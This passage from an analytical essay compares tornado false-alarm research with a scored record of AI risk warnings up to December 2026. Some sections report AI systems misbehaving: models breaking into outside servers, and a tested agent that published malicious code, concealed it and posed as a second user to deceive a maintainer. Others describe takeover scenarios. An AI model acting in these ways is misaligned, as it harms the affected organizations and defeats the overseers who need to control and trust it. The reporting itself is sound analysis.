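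They also found that false alarms and longer warning times had about equal and opposite effects on casualties. This suggests that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to get better detection, and it counts against the cost-loss argument for warning more readily. Lim and colleagues report that the service's false alarms, detection and warning times have all fallen since 2012. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons said there is merit in reducing false alarms.

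Casualty records do not show what anyone did after a warning, so the cry-wolf effect is only one possible explanation for the deaths. Forecasters may issue more false alarms where tornadoes are hard to see or develop quickly, and those tornadoes may also be harder for residents to escape. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences, but their controls may have missed this one.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned residents of counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning. Between 2008 and 2010 they completed 804 interviews about 17 events, usually within a few weeks of the event. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio over the previous three years were less likely to have taken protective action. But the county's ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were, and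 the simple correlation between the two was only 0.075.

People barely notice the false-alarm ratio, so it is odd that it would change their behavior. They may be reacting to experiences they can't summarize as a number. But the choice of counties may also explain part of the result. Each event came from one county, so the 804 interviews cover only about 17 different false-alarm records, and the counties differed in many other ways. For example, one had a violent tornado and another only a false alarm, which could easily affect how many people took shelter. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and the people who did were disproportionately female, white and over 65.

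In a study covering many more counties, Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys in 2016, with 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, and compared the answers with five years of local warning records. On average, respondents thought 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false, while the true average was about 87%. Their estimates were essentially uncorrelated with their county's record, and the record did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past warning.

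The surveys are large enough to make a large effect unlikely. Judging by the reported significance levels, a county false-alarm ratio 15 percentage points higher, roughly the typical difference between counties, probably reduces the odds of acting by no more than about 8%. However, a county's record is a noisy measure of how reliable its warnings are, and this noise makes any real effect look smaller. The average county had about 12 warnings in the five years. If each warning has a 13% chance of coming true, about one in five counties with 12 warnings will see only false alarms by chance.

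People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point in the perceived false alarm rate. This does not establish that false alarms encourage people to take shelter, because those who take shelter every time have more reason to notice when no tornado comes, and people who worry about tornadoes may remember more of both true and false alarms. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk* (Whitmer, Schroeder and colleagues, 2017) has the same problem. It found that people who had experienced false alarms saw the danger as greater and wanted warnings more. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke, which instead found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

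Dow and Cutter's 1998 study of how people responded to repeated hurricane warnings is the usual evidence against a cry-wolf effect for hurricanes. Trainor and colleagues cite it as finding that false alarms did not significantly change whether people would evacuate the next time. But people can follow a hurricane forecast for days, and a storm that turns away at the last moment is plainly real, so residents who evacuated have little reason to think the forecasters invented the danger. The finding is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a siren that sounds ten minutes before a tornado they cannot see.

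### Why the field results conflict

The studies' findings differ partly because each counts different things as false alarms. The weather service counts a tornado warning as false if the tornado touches down outside the warned area or after the warning expires, or if nobody can confirm that a tornado formed. Residents who hear the wind, see the hail and learn that a tornado hit the next county may feel that the warning was right. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie, and about 9% could not say.

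False alarms should affect trust differently under these definitions. People who think the forecasters had good reason to warn have learned little about their competence or honesty, while people who suspect a lie have learned a great deal. The official ratio counts both cases the same way. The differing definitions may also explain why Lim and colleagues' respondents estimated so few false alarms, and why their estimates of false alarms and of accuracy were almost unrelated.

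Most people don't seem to resent a false tornado warning. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, relief and gratitude rose sharply when a warning proved false, and anger did not change. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, although 44% said it would make them more critical. They were predicting their own behavior, and their answers may be too flattering. Among the reasons people gave for ignoring a real warning, disbelief in its accuracy (11%) was much less common than a belief that the storm was no threat (33%). A further 21% said that previous experience, which could include false alarms, indicated they were not in danger.

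A well-informed household should sometimes respond to warnings as before, even when the false-alarm record gets worse. If the false-alarm ratio rises from 75% to 87%, the chance that a warning is true falls by about half, from 25% to 13%. A family should still take shelter if the expected benefit was more than twice the burden before the change. Sheltering in a basement takes only a few minutes, so for people who have one the change will rarely matter. Residents of mobile homes must go somewhere else, perhaps in dangerous weather, so they have more reason to discount the warnings. The best response to the same record therefore differs between households, and an average can hide these differences.

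Surveys and death records also measure different things. The surveys ask whether people did anything, which for Lim and colleagues included collecting supplies. Deaths depend on whether people reached a safe place in time. False alarms could therefore increase deaths without changing survey answers if they make people slower to reach safety. About 55% of respondents in those surveys said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning. In the simulated control room, checking kept people from ignoring true alarms, and the only harm was some lost orders. A family that spends several minutes looking for the tornado may reach shelter too late, even if it would answer "yes" when asked whether it took action.

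Some evidence supports this explanation. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly to alarms when at least 39% were true and much more slowly when only 25% were. Lim and colleagues cite research on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which found that residents accustomed to frequent false alarms did not respond promptly. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to record whether and when people reached shelter and compare this with each household's history of warnings.

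## AI risk warnings since 2019 and what became of them

A tornado warning expires within the hour, so forecasters soon know whether it was a false alarm. Most warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have no expiry date, and some include no criteria for deciding whether the danger has arrived. To find out what became of one, we have to start from its original wording, because people often make a warning sound more certain when they retell it.

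### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed four such applications: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages.

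The announcement gave no date or probability. OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" these uses, called its decision an experiment, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. People now usually remember the warning as a claim that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release". The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts those words in quotation marks, but they don't appear in the announcement.

OpenAI then released increasingly large versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It left time between releases to study the risks and benefits, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI's partners at Cornell University had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible,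 compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles to imitate a disinformation campaign.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but said it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

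By the time OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, nobody had seen the feared misuse of the model. The Decoder suggests that this was partly because alternatives were already available. OpenAI's broader claim that such technology was reducing the cost of fake content and disinformation campaigns has held up better. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the company reported that five such operations had used its newer models for tasks such as writing comments and articles, but that the models did not seem to have noticeably increased their audience.

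### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The open letter had 27,565 signatures by early May, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. It asked labs and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety protocols, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

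The letter says that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". It raises its more specific fears as questions, such as whether we should "automate away all the jobs" or "risk loss of control of our civilization". It does not say that any of this will happen, how likely it is, or when it would happen. The six months it mentions is the length of the pause the signatories wanted, not a prediction of when a disaster would occur.

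The major labs did not pause. One checkable claim in the letter, that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", has proved right. By April 2026, according to The Decoder, a model from the AI company Anthropic had scored 94% on a test of real software engineering tasks and 98% on that year's US Mathematical Olympiad.

The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on May 30, 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

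This sentence recommends a priority and implies only that the risk is big enough to deserve one. People who thought extinction 1% likely and people who thought it 50% likely could both sign it. The Center's introduction says that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to show how many experts share those concerns. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence", so he was not describing the systems of 2023.

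### Hinton's five to 20 years

Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. He had previously thought that smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away. In an interview that Technology Times reprinted, he said he now expected the "crunch time" in five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. He added that he "wouldn't rule out a year or two" and still wouldn't rule out 100 years. He did not say how likely the five-to-20-year range was to be right.

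He did give a probability in early 2024, in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that AI would get smarter than humans in the next 20 years "with a probability of 0.5". The magazine connected this with faster progress in AI, but the new forecast was if anything slower than the old one, because it left a 50% chance that AI would surpass humans after 2044, and the earlier range had ended in 2043.

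Both forecasts are about when AI will become smarter than people, not how likely it is to do harm after that. The period covered by the first does not begin until 2028. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

At the same event, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano gave a much more urgent warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". These periods end in November 2029 and November 2027. Christiano did not put a number on "high" or "meaningful" in the remarks Field quotes.

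### Amodei on office jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The word "could" leaves the probability open. Amodei repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026.

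The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), but the job market was weaker than that suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The rate fell only because people left the labor force, since those who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labor force, now about 170 million people, had shrunk by a million over the year. Even if that million were all counted as unemployed, the rate would still be below 5%.

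Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) described this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. Both can be right, since McCrory was describing the present and the period Amodei's warnings cover has more than three years left.

The overall rate is also a poor guide to office jobs. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, according to a November 2026 Axios story, *1m+ missing jobs*. Most of the gap came from employers not hiring, which is how we would expect entry-level jobs to disappear. However, the figure covers white-collar jobs at every level, and the report names AI only as a possible cause.

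A different forecast by Amodei, which was not a warning of harm, has passed its deadline. In March 2025 he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this may have been true at Anthropic but was not true of the software industry as a whole.

### A scenario with dates

The most detailed warning with specific dates is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who criticized the "coffeepocalypse" argument. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone around 2030.

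AI 2027 presented this as a plausible course of events and did not claim that each one would happen on its date. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AI that could do people's work was already 2028. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now usually told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. He and his co-authors published a revised forecasting model with later dates that December. These revisions do not settle whether the original warning was a false alarm, because its main events are due in 2027.

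### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Three of the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly limited the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave the model to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others, so that they could fix important software first.

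Anthropic offered much more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. When Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

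The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was probably justified in this case. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said from his own experience that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong or low quality until about a month before, when "the world switched".

Anthropic warned that attackers could use the model if everyone got access before it had developed safeguards, and it then prevented such early access. As with the Y2K repairs, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but we can check whether AI finds flaws on the scale that Anthropic described.

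Later evidence suggests that it does. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%, so the number they exploit also roughly doubled.

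Repairs have been slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list, which marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people responsible for the software.

Anthropic said in April that it would release models of this class more widely once it had tested its safeguards. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in those fields can apply to use the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5.2.

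### Break-ins, swarms and codes

The 2023 letter had also said nobody, including the developers, could "reliably control" the most powerful AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a "significant security incident" in which a combination of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said three of its models had broken into three other organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The incidents therefore show that these models can act far outside their task, but not how often they would do so with every safeguard in place.

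In Toronto, Christiano also described a test of a Claude agent by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent published malicious code to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a second identity to pose as an ordinary user and argue that its request was reasonable.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei gave his most urgent warning so far. ABC News reported that he wanted the industry to slow down, and that he warned swarms of AI agents could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to 12 months if companies did not put more work into safeguards. That period runs from March to September 2027, but even then it will be hard to judge whether he was right, because swarms may never use such an ability and the warning will not apply if companies do add safeguards.

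The most recent warning was published only hours ago, on December 5, 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately, and both told the American government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or reveal the methods.

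The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They did not say when an attack might become possible, but both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. British officials have confirmed that the discovery is valid and new, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It is still unclear whether anyone will exploit the weaknesses.

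### Thresholds set too low, and harms few people foresaw

Some early proposals tried to define how large a model had to be to be dangerous, measuring size by the number of calculations used to train it. In 2023, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations, arguing that such models could pose an existential risk if their goals were badly wrong. The rules included outside audits and a commitment by developers to withdraw any model they could not prove trustworthy.

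The lower limit was out of date before the proposal appeared. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 2-70B, which anyone could download from that summer, took more than 10²³ calculations to train. Neither it nor the many larger models that followed caused a catastrophe. The proposal was a rule for managing a possible danger, so it can't count as a false alarm, but its limit was too low. The pause letter set its limit at GPT-4, which public models passed long ago.

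The public had little warning of other harms. Neither OpenAI's 2019 list nor the two 2023 statements mention people becoming dependent on chatbots, although a research paper cited in the pause letter had discussed the risks of treating chatbots as human. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

Volunteers who maintain free software faced a much smaller problem that the main warnings also did not cover. OpenAI had worried about spam, but not about the mass of worthless security reports that Kroah-Hartman's colleagues called "AI slop". The burden continued after models improved. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in 2026 that he was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports.

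### The record in December 2026

| Warning | Date, probability or condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: people could use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | None | Partly fulfilled, by later models; no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 by November 2019 |
| Pause letter, March 2023: advanced AI can pose profound risks | None; asked for a pause of at least six months | Impossible to score |
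| Extinction statement, May 2023: the risk should be a global priority | None | Impossible to score |
| Hinton, 2023: smarter-than-human AI | Five to 20 years (2028 to 2043) | Still open |
| The Future Society, 2023: models above 10²³ calculations could pose an existential risk | If their goals are badly wrong | Impossible to score, but the threshold was too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: superintelligence, possibly followed by human extinction | End of 2027; extinction around 2030 in one ending | Still open; the authors moved their own estimates later during 2025 |
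| Amodei, May 2025: half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% | "Could", in one to five years (2026 to 2030) | Still open; unemployment is 4.0% |
| Anthropic, April 2026: attackers could exploit Mythos Preview's skills | If released without safeguards | Skills confirmed; harm impossible to score, because Anthropic withheld the model |
| Amodei, September 2026: a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet | Six to 12 months (March to September 2027), without more safeguards | Still open |
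| Christiano, November 2026: AI takeover | "High risk" within three years (November 2029) | Still open |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026: weaknesses in widely used cryptography | No date; no immediate threat | Weaknesses confirmed; harm still open |

None of these warnings is strictly a false alarm, because none gave a time period that has since ended. The table leaves out the July break-ins because the companies reported them after they happened.

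### A search for disproved predictions

In early 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people worry about AI risk, searched for AI warnings that had clearly failed. The writer was responding to people such as the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, who had said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because new systems kept coming out without ending the world.

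The writer first examined several published accusations of this kind and found that none cited a specific prediction that had proved wrong. Some accusers treated a call for regulation as a forecast of disaster. Others criticized Hinton, whose 20-year forecast period does not end until 2043. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions that had been disproved, and judged that none of the replies gave one.

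The replies contained some weaker cases, including The Future Society's threshold, which the writer considered a mistake that had contributed to the impression of crying wolf. The replies also accused the protest group StopAI of once saying that any model above 10²³ calculations risked causing human extinction, demanding that developers delete such models, and later removing this from its website. The writer found the accusation plausible but could not verify it. Several people brought up GPT-2, and the writer answered that OpenAI had delayed it over misinformation and other misuse, not because it might end the world. Other replies cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, but he has repeatedly refused to say when he expects a catastrophe.

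A commenter on the post also brought up the popular Twitter account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, saying one of its posts had implied that researchers caught a model trying to escape in the real world, when this had happened in an experiment. Another commenter compared the posts and thought the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. A third pointed out that most of the proposed computing thresholds would have triggered rules such as legal liability rather than a ban.

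The writer also looked for experts who had predicted that trains or electricity would end the world, but found only fears of more limited harm, such as a Victorian theory that the motion of trains drove passengers insane. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists rejected the idea.

The search was informal, and the writer acknowledged its limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers were disproportionately on the writer's side of the debate. The writer was not neutral either. They had found both the historical comparison and the charge of failed predictions fairly weak from the start, and they considered superintelligence within ten years more likely than not. Still, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf if AI capable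 of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at the most.

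## What the models say about the credibility of AI warnings

None of the main AI warnings since 2019 has reached the end of its stated period, but critics already say that the people who gave them have cried wolf. Part of Kevin Roose's complaint about a "crying wolf problem", made at the DealBook Summit in late 2024, was that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster. We can test that claim with polls, but whether people should discount the warnings depends largely on how we read what the warners said.

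### The charge and the replies

The harshest accusation of crying wolf comes from Jones (2026), who also fears AI and wrote *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for Pull the Plug, a British campaign group that had helped organize a march for AI safety in London. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jones replied that neither Coxon nor Hubinger had offered any evidence.

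Jones accuses the industry of "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product sound powerful. Newspapers repeat scary numbers free of charge, perhaps just before a company sells shares. Calls for regulation may be attempts to burden rivals. Earlier warnings predicted lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and Jones says "None of that has come to pass". But Jones also calls the threat from rogue AI "very real" and fears that exaggeration will stop people from taking it seriously.

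Defenders of the warners can answer part of this criticism. They can point out that some deadlines are still open, and that people who warned about future systems did not expect GPT-4 to end the world, so its safe release hardly counts against them. Jones's "none" was too strong in October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. But these replies don't address the complaint about motives. If companies would raise the alarm whatever they believed, their alarms would carry no information, even if no deadline had ever passed.

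The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport made a narrower charge in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, published soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He argues that the company presented a modest improvement as a catastrophe. An earlier Anthropic model had already found more than 500 serious software flaws. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1%, up from 66.6%. Other researchers reported that small, cheap models could find the flaws that Anthropic had publicized. Newport concludes that we should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

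This evidence was weaker than it looked. Going from 66.6% to 83.1% roughly halves the share of tasks that a model fails. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that AISLE, the firm behind the small-model test, had shown each model the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint. AISLE described its results as an upper bound on what those models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Counts of software flaws later rose, which supports Anthropic's general warning, but the counts don't show how much of the increase is due to Mythos.

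### Ten unfulfilled warnings

Suppose one person has given ten warnings about AI and none has come true. We can use the two-type model to work out how much this should lower the odds that the person is informed rather than indiscriminate.

If the warnings were confident predictions, which an informed warner gets right 80% of the time and an indiscriminate one 10%, the odds are multiplied by

(0.2/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 1/3,400,000.

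Almost no initial trust could survive that. If they were warnings of improbable events, which come true 5% of the time for an informed warner and 0.1% for an indiscriminate one, the factor is

(0.95/0.999)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An audience that started at 50% should then still give the warner a 38% chance of being informed.

The two results differ by a factor of about two million, so a dispute over whether AI warners have cried wolf may be a dispute over how confident they were, which most of them didn't say. For extinction, the low-probability reading seems closer to the wording, since the 2023 statement called only for making the risk a priority and Hubinger's figure is "more than" 10%. Critics can fairly object that many warners sounded far surer than that and shouldn't get to choose the low number afterwards.

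Both calculations also assume that all ten periods have ended. Suppose each warning covers ten years, the event is equally likely in any of them, and three years have passed. The chance that the event would have happened by now is 24% if the warner is informed and was 80% confident, and 3% if the warner is indiscriminate. Each warning whose event has not yet happened then multiplies the odds that the warner is informed by 0.76/0.97, or 0.78, instead of 0.22.

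Another problem is that many of the warnings concern the same danger. If ten people each give a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, and it doesn't, that outcome is a single piece of evidence about their shared estimate. Counting it once cuts the odds that their estimate was better than a skeptic's 0.1% to about 90% of their earlier value, while counting it ten times would cut them to about 35%.

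The next table shows how much of the original odds would remain after ten unfulfilled warnings, depending on how we count them:

| What the ten warnings cover | Confident (80% against 10%) | Low-probability (5% against 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate dangers, all periods over | 0.00003% | 60% |
| Ten separate dangers, three years into ten | 9% | 86% |
| One danger, period over | 22% | 95% |
| One danger, three years into ten | 78% | 98.5% |

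The record since 2019 falls somewhere between these cases. If it covers three separate dangers, and three years of the warnings' ten-year period have passed, the odds keep 48% of their original value under the confident reading and 96% under the other. A warner who sets a new deadline each time an old one passes creates a new trial, so these allowances would not protect someone who kept doing so.

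A fulfilled warning can greatly change the result. With nine failures and one success, the odds still fall by a factor of about 95,000 on the confident reading. On the low-probability reading they rise 32-fold, because an indiscriminate warner would almost never have been right about something so unlikely. An increase that large is justified only for events that seemed to have a one-in-a-thousand chance beforehand, and most of the AI warnings with some claim to success were about more ordinary harms.

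### Extinction, misuse and jobs

**Extinction and takeover.** We can learn very little from the record here, since on Hubinger's estimate even a quiet decade would leave the odds at 90% of what they were. An audience that wants to learn more in the meantime has to look at events that should come first if the danger is real. The break-ins of July 2026 are the obvious candidates. If people who fear a takeover had thought such incidents 80% likely by now, and skeptics 40% likely, the break-ins would double the odds in favor of the first group. I chose those percentages for illustration, and both sides can now adjust theirs to suit the outcome. A skeptic could also say that people had disabled some of the safeguards, so the incidents were likely on either view.

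**Misuse and cyberattack.** The warners have done best in this area. Suppose we count the fear about GPT-2 as a false alarm (although it had no date) and the later influence operations and surge in software flaws as two true ones. These harms weren't very surprising, so let an informed warner be right 60% of the time and an indiscriminate one 30%. This record would multiply the odds that the warners are informed by 2 × 2 × (0.4/0.7), or about 2.3, raising trust from 50% to 70%.

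This is somewhat generous to the warners, because outsiders have mostly confirmed that AI can find software flaws, and not yet that attackers have used it to do damage on the scale people feared. A company that says its model is good at breaking into software can also make that true by building the model. A correct claim of this kind shows that the company describes its products accurately, but it's weaker evidence that the company can foresee what other people will do with them.

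**Jobs.** If the "could" in Amodei's warning meant a 50% chance, spread evenly over the four years from May 2026, and a skeptic would have said 5%, the months so far have lowered the odds that Amodei is right rather than the skeptic by only about 6%. Unemployment of 10% or more would probably build up gradually, however, so a rate of 4.0% should lower the odds somewhat more than that. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code, which failed for the industry as a whole, is also relevant because it depended on how fast businesses would adopt AI. Its failure is a good reason to expect the effect on jobs later than Amodei did, but weaker evidence about whether the effect will come.

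Success in one area should raise trust in another only to the extent that both rely on the same skills or evidence. If *r* is 0.3 between cyberattack and extinction warnings, a good record that raised trust in cyberattack warnings from 50% to 70% would raise trust in extinction warnings from 50% to only 56%. Someone who thinks extinction warnings rest on speculation and cyberattack warnings rest on tests would choose a much lower *r*. I don't know of a way to measure *r*.

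### What a company gains or loses by raising the alarm

In Morris's model, raising an alarm lowers a warner's credibility if the audience suspects the warner of wanting alarm, and raises it if the audience suspects the warner of hiding danger. People suspect AI companies of both. Jones thinks they exaggerate the dangers to look powerful, but we expect most manufacturers to play down the dangers of their products.

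The incentive may depend on who is listening. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that engineers, investors and corporate customers take Amodei's warnings as a sign of diligence, while the general public comes to associate the company with danger. Airlines avoided this by keeping safety out of their advertising. By the 1930s their unwritten rules excluded even pictures of mountains and night flights. In September 2026 Axios reported that AI labs had been worried about the public's dislike of AI since before the latest warnings from Anthropic insiders.

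Amodei disputes that the warnings caused this dislike. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Amodei calls it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, and says the crisis goes back decades. Amodei thinks the fairest criticism is that AI companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised. Nobody in this argument has measured how a warning affects a company's sales or share price, so the direction of the bias is still a matter of judgment.

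In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults taken on September 13–15, 2026, about half said that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% called the warnings marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). If a listener thinks sincerity is twice as likely as marketing, then in the last round of Morris's game, with a signal that is right 90% of the time, an alarm from this source should raise the listener's probability of danger from 50% to 70%. An alarm from a fully trusted source would raise it to 90%. So that much suspicion justifies discounting the warnings, but by far less than Newport's "almost entirely".

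What a company admits also matters. "Our model can find flaws that experts missed" is a warning, but it is also an advertisement. Later in his post, Hubinger conceded that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether the company would have one in time. A company that wanted only to impress its customers would have little reason to publish that, so the admission should raise Hubinger's reputation with people who suspect hype.

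Costly actions can separate sincere warners from insincere ones only if the insincere would find them too expensive. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public delayed sales but brought Anthropic a lot of publicity. Suppose a sincere company would withhold such a model 80% of the time and a publicity seeker 40%. If we started with even odds that the company was sincere, withholding the model would raise them to two to one. If the publicity were worth more than the lost sales, both kinds of company would withhold it and we would learn nothing about their sincerity. A leading company would also lose less by calling for the whole industry to slow down than by slowing down alone, because its rivals would have to slow down too.

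Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as marketing. Giving up a job and attacking both former employers is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not much evidence that Coxon was right. People also resign over mistaken beliefs, and a colleague who found the danger unconvincing would have had no reason to resign and make news.

If independent testers can reproduce an attack, the company's motive for reporting it no longer matters. Outside checks like this work for software flaws and could work for the weaknesses in cryptography once it is safe to reveal them. Testers can't settle whether a future system will escape human control, but they can check the smaller claims on which such a forecast relies. As with the engineer's inspections in Orzach's model, a company would gain most by promising in advance that testers can publish everything they find.

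Newport's advice to wait for verification also doesn't account for the harm that waiting can do. By the cost-loss rule, people who think a company's warning has only a 10% chance of being true should still check their code immediately if doing so would prevent a break-in that costs more than ten times as much as the check.

### Should AI warners share one reputation?

Companies, academics, former employees and campaigners have different motives but often rely on the same arguments. If a company raises a false alarm because it exaggerated to attract investors, *r* between the company and a university researcher might be only 0.1. If both relied on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems acquire goals, *r* might be 0.8, and the researcher should lose nearly as much trust as the company.

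A single label such as "AI doomers" makes professors lose credibility because of companies' sales tactics, and it can also make ten endorsements of one argument look like ten separate findings. Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, so their agreement helps rule out some motives. But it does little to rule out a shared mistake, because they worked at the same company and probably saw much of the same evidence.

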